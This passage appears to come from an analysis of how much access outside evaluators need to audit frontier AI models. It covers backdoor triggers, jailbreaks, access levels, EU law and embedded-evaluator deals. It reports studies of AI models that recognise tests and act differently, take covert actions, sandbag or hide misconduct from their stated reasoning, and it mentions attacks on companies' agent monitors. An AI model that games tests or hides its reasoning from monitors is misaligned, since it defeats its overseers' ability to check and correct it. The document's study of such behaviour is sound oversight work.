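The first premise is hard to dispute. Suppose someone has given the lunch assistant a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes it recommend satay to everyone after a certain three-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible phrases, and an evaluator who tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. Real backdoors may have more obvious triggers, but Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have been unreliable for finding them. This supports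 the second premise. They report the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

The third premise covers cases where a model's refusals hide what it can do, or where it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Both look reassuring in a black-box result.

The fourth premise depends on the available tools. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) matches methods to the access they require. *Gradients* show how a small change in the input or the weights affects a chosen output, so an evaluator can use them to work out which words to change to make satay more likely, instead of changing words at random. With fine-tuning, the evaluator can try to restore an ability that safety training has suppressed. With access to internal activity, they can look for a pattern that accompanies lying, then strengthen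 or weaken it and see whether the answers change.

Evaluators need the weights to support claims that a failure is absent or that a risk stays below some limit, but not to show that a failure can occur, so this argument doesn't justify opening every model. Attacks that use the weights can overstate the danger from ordinary customers. A developer still can't dismiss them as unrealistic, because attackers have far more time than evaluators and somebody might steal the weights.

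Tlaie and Farrell consider it an advantage that white-box methods can reveal harmful abilities regardless of how a company deploys the model. This is also a limitation for anyone who wants to know how often the product causes harm, because that rate depends on the deployment. Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that one model can behave very differently in different applications.

### Apollo Research's case

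Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the auditing institute AVERI, applies the argument to models that recognise when they are being tested. Apollo argues that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so evaluators need access to the model's internal activity to detect the recognition. Apollo argues that they also need a way to suppress this recognition, to find out how the model behaves without it.

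Apollo's best evidence is the size of the effect in its scheming experiments with OpenAI. Removing o3's reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary API customers can't edit a model's reasoning, so outsiders could not have run this experiment without OpenAI's help. But because the researchers edited text and did not need to examine the network, the result is a better argument for giving evaluators access to the model's reasoning than to its internal activity.

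The argument for giving evaluators access to a model's internal activity depends more on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found unspoken signs that the model recognised a test at a rate of 6.5%, while the model stated this recognition at a rate of only 0.8%. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of this recognition. These figures do not measure how recognising a test affected the model's behaviour.

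Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume that models always recognize tests and that this always affects black-box results. That may be a sensible precaution, but it goes beyond the evidence. The effects Anthropic has reported are mostly modest, and in OpenAI's study of warnings, the models behaved worse in tests than in real use. Apollo also stands to benefit, because it tests models for the leading companies and would receive the access it recommends.

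It recommends that outside evaluators get at least the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and all relevant tools. If the company can suppress the model's recognition of tests, it should offer outsiders an endpoint with that recognition suppressed. Outsiders should also generally get whatever access the company's own evaluators used. This last recommendation is the most persuasive, because if a safety claim depends on an experiment that nobody outside the company can run, outside reviewers can check only whether the company's description of the experiment is plausible.

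### Whether white-box methods have found more

Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on models with public weights in which attacks on a model's internal activity or weights exposed dangerous abilities or misconduct that questioning the model had missed entirely. They also report that white-box methods have been the most useful for finding possible sandbagging in these models.

There is little evidence either way for closed models. According to the same paper, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on one by January 2026. The findings on Claude come from Anthropic, which could use its own weights. Outsiders have made important discoveries about commercial systems with other kinds of access, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. METR also lists two three-week projects in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the companies' internal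 agents and found new vulnerabilities in both. Such work requires access to the monitoring system but not necessarily to the model's weights.

White-box access would therefore probably help outsiders evaluate closed models, but nobody has measured by how much. A fair comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same model and the same number of weeks, with white-box access for only one of them. Otherwise, the team with deeper access may find more only because it also had more time and information.

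### Three access levels

Companies describe the access they give in different ways, which makes evaluations hard to compare. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers through an API, earlier checkpoints, raw reasoning, a variant without refusals, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | Internal activity, gradients, fine-tuning towards any chosen goal, full access to the filters |
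| Information | System prompt, tools and permissions, main topics of training, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

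They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in ability, and AL3 for still larger gains or when the release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies today.

AL2 can help evaluators measure rare answers by giving them token probabilities. Suppose the lunch assistant answers a certain message with "try the satay" once in 10,000 times. By the rule of three, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With token probabilities, the evaluator can multiply the chances of the three words after a single pass through the network. If they are 2%, 5% and 10%, the answer has a probability of one in 10,000. This calculation gives the probability of only that exact wording. If the model reasons before it answers, the evaluator also has to sample the reasoning, because the token probabilities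 depend on it.

AL1 gives evaluators more than the term "black-box" suggests, because it includes a variant without refusals, which ordinary customers don't get. Evaluators have often received less than AL1. According to Charnock and colleagues, for example, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AL2 falls short of the minimum that Apollo wants because it doesn't include access to the model's internal activity.

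More time can also make the test less relevant to the product. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably in the 20 business days before release.

The levels also describe depth of access much better than closeness to the deployed product. An evaluator with AL3 gets the system prompt, the filters and the design of the agent software, but no level includes the assembled product or records of its use. Even an evaluator with the highest level of access might therefore not know how often users get bad advice.

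### Matching access to the claim

For that reason, it is better to start from the claim and ask for the least access that could support it:

| Claim | Least access that could support it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product causes harm at a certain rate | The live product or an exact reproduction, with a representative sample of conversations | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
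| The product runs the tested model | Repeated queries and a trusted reference for a warning, or attestation for proof | Whether the prompts, filters and settings are the same |
| Even a skilled attacker could not get the model to do a certain task | A variant without refusals, raw reasoning, fine-tuning and several weeks | Methods that attackers discover later |
| The model is not concealing misconduct | Reasoning that evaluators can read and edit, internal activity, a way to suppress test recognition, and training records | Anything that these methods fail to detect |
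| The safeguards withstand attack | The final configuration of the product, with permission to attack it | Untried attacks and later changes |

For the first claim, about the harm rate, an evaluator needs to query the original system and count its harmful answers, but doesn't need the weights, which contain no record of those answers. Outsiders have tried and failed to rebuild chatbots through the API with circulated system prompts, so reproducing the system would require the provider's help.

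The access evaluators need to test the claim about a system's abilities depends on the access attackers have. If the weights are public, evaluators need to be able to fine-tune the system. If attackers can only use a chat website, testing a variant that doesn't refuse may be enough.

Deeper access makes a clean result more informative because evaluators can check more explanations for it, but no amount of access can prove that a model conceals nothing. If the model still behaves well when evaluators suppress its ability to recognize tests, and its internal activity shows no sign of deception, concealment becomes less likely. But evaluators can suppress only the kinds of recognition they have found, and a detector that works on deliberately planted flaws may miss those that arise naturally.

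Testing safeguards requires the exact configuration that customers will get. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI reported that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version of GPT-5.5 blocked all known serious cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI could not confirm this claim because it could not properly test that final configuration. White-box access to an earlier version would not have allowed it to do so.

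METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how to use the table. Suppose a bank wants Sol to work on its payment software in Codex, and an employee reads METR's results. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw reasoning, a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026).

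This access is good for finding out what Sol can do. If METR reports that the model completed a difficult attack, the bank should believe that it can. A failure would be less conclusive because the access doesn't include fine-tuning. METR could also find misconduct that Sol plans in its raw reasoning. But without access to Sol's internal activity or a way to suppress its recognition of tests, METR would have trouble ruling out misconduct that Sol keeps out of that reasoning.

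The bank also wants to know how often Sol will damage its software. METR's Codex setup may resemble the product, but it doesn't contain the bank's code, permissions or staff. The bank would learn much more from a trial in Codex on a copy of its payment software, with its usual instructions, than from the weights. If the bank goes ahead months later, it should first check whether Codex still uses the checkpoint that METR tested. If it relies on OpenAI's filters to stop an attacker who hijacks the agent, someone has to test that by attacking the product with those filters on.

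### Objections to deeper access

Companies have good reason to worry about giving evaluators a copy of the weights. An evaluator could leak them, lose them or use them to build a weapon. Attackers could also steal them from the evaluator. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

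The usual reply is that evaluators can study weights without possessing them. Tlaie and Farrell call this *de facto white-box* access. The evaluator writes a program that measures the network's internal activity, and the company runs it on its own servers and returns the results. The company can also use a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from whoever runs the machine.

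This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the results can contain secrets too. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If the list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, at most 4,000 of the sets of scores an outsider collects are mathematically independent, and the rest are combinations of those. By counting the independent sets, the outsider learns the length of the list, which is part of the model's secret design. Charnock and colleagues give this kind of leak as a reason for caution even with grey-box access. A company can limit how many scores an evaluator collects, but that also limits the evaluation.

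Having evaluators work on-site is another way to guard against theft. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called this the preferred format but said it was not yet feasible. By October 2026, METR had staff in Anthropic's offices, so at least one company had found a way.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because the same fact can be commercially valuable and relevant to safety. How a company rewards a model during training may explain both why its products are good and why they sometimes cheat. A non-disclosure agreement protects the secret but can keep the public from learning of a danger. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its results on GPT-5.6 Sol. A better arrangement lets the company remove narrowly defined secrets and lets the evaluator tell readers how the removals affect the conclusion.

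Evaluators also have secrets, especially their test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, Google can't see an evaluator's test prompts. It also mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. This speed is encouraging for question-and-answer tests, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large computations.

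Privacy matters most for records of real use. An evaluator who wants to measure ChatGPT's harm rate would want to read users' conversations, but people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces. A company can keep the conversations private by running the evaluator's graders itself and reporting only the counts. The evaluator would still need to check the company's work, for example by adding conversations with known failures and seeing whether they are counted.

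A research endpoint that reproduces the product would let evaluators test it without access to private conversations or secret weights. It would use the product's own system prompt, routing and filters, record which checkpoint replied, and let evaluators switch off one of these layers at a time. They could then run their own test conversations and find out whether a filter or the model was responsible for a result. The company might run the endpoint differently from the product, so evaluators would need to compare the two regularly. Such an endpoint would be more useful for checking claims about products than many deeper forms of access, and it would expose less of the model.

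Direct access takes staff time, because somebody has to prepare the systems, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, possibly just before a release. To save time, Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person. But giving evaluators too little time can waste the access. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they first got two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement their own report called significantly worse than a human researcher's.

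Deeper access can also make evaluators more dependent on the company, which may not invite them back after a critical report. Governments also depend on the company when access is voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Separate funding helps, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but funding doesn't give evaluators access to a company's systems.

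### What the law requires

In the EU, the authorities have the strongest right of access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess whether the company complies with the Act when its documents are not enough to tell. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work, but a university laboratory can't invoke Article 92 itself. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that doesn't provide it.

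For evaluations that companies arrange themselves, the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define this in technical terms. According to Charnock and colleagues, Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. It also requires companies to give evaluation teams the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where relevant. Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, gives outside evaluators access to the model's raw reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

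Charnock and colleagues infer that the Code also requires at least AL1 before release, arguing that if a company can safely provide these versions after release, it can provide them before. That inference seems reasonable, but they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. The Code is even less clear about access to internal activity. Apollo reads Appendix 3.4 as giving a company's *own* evaluators access to activity and gradients where appropriate, and wants official guidance that would give outside evaluators similar access. A company can also skip outside evaluation altogether under the Code's rule on similar models.

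EU law already goes further for large online platforms. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the Digital Services Act gives auditors comprehensive access to source code and all data relevant to the audit. This suggests lawmakers could require deep access to AI systems too, though source code reveals much less about a neural network than about ordinary software.

In the US, companies have made voluntary commitments instead. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under the pledge, the companies decide which evaluators to invite and what to show them.

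### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly did the same.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if Faculty does good work, Accenture seems to fail that test.

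METR's arrangement is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

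Most of Anthropic's evaluators don't have these terms. The company plans three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators conduct narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

OpenAI's plans caused more conflict. In October it dismissed three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November it announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

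| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
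| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and results |
| Goodfire | Debugging and alignment of models during training | Researchers who analyse the models' internal activity |

Goodfire's work may be the first substantial use of white-box methods by outsiders on a closed frontier model. But it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit, even though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

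Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo therefore doesn't have to pretend it knows less than it does, but readers could still miss the most important evidence.

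Critics deny that this amounts to employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and approves the models, documents and researchers available to Transluce. OpenAI describes METR's assignment as narrower than METR had proposed. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The criticism seems fair on the published terms. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and discussions with engineers "based on what each evaluation needs", which could be much less than an employee would see.

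The agreements also deepen evaluators' access to the models more than they bring evaluators closer to the deployed product. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use. METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, which protects users but prevents the team from checking harm rates directly against their conversations. To find out how often ChatGPT or Claude gives users dangerous advice, outsiders would need a further agreement that covers the finished product and at least the counts from its records.
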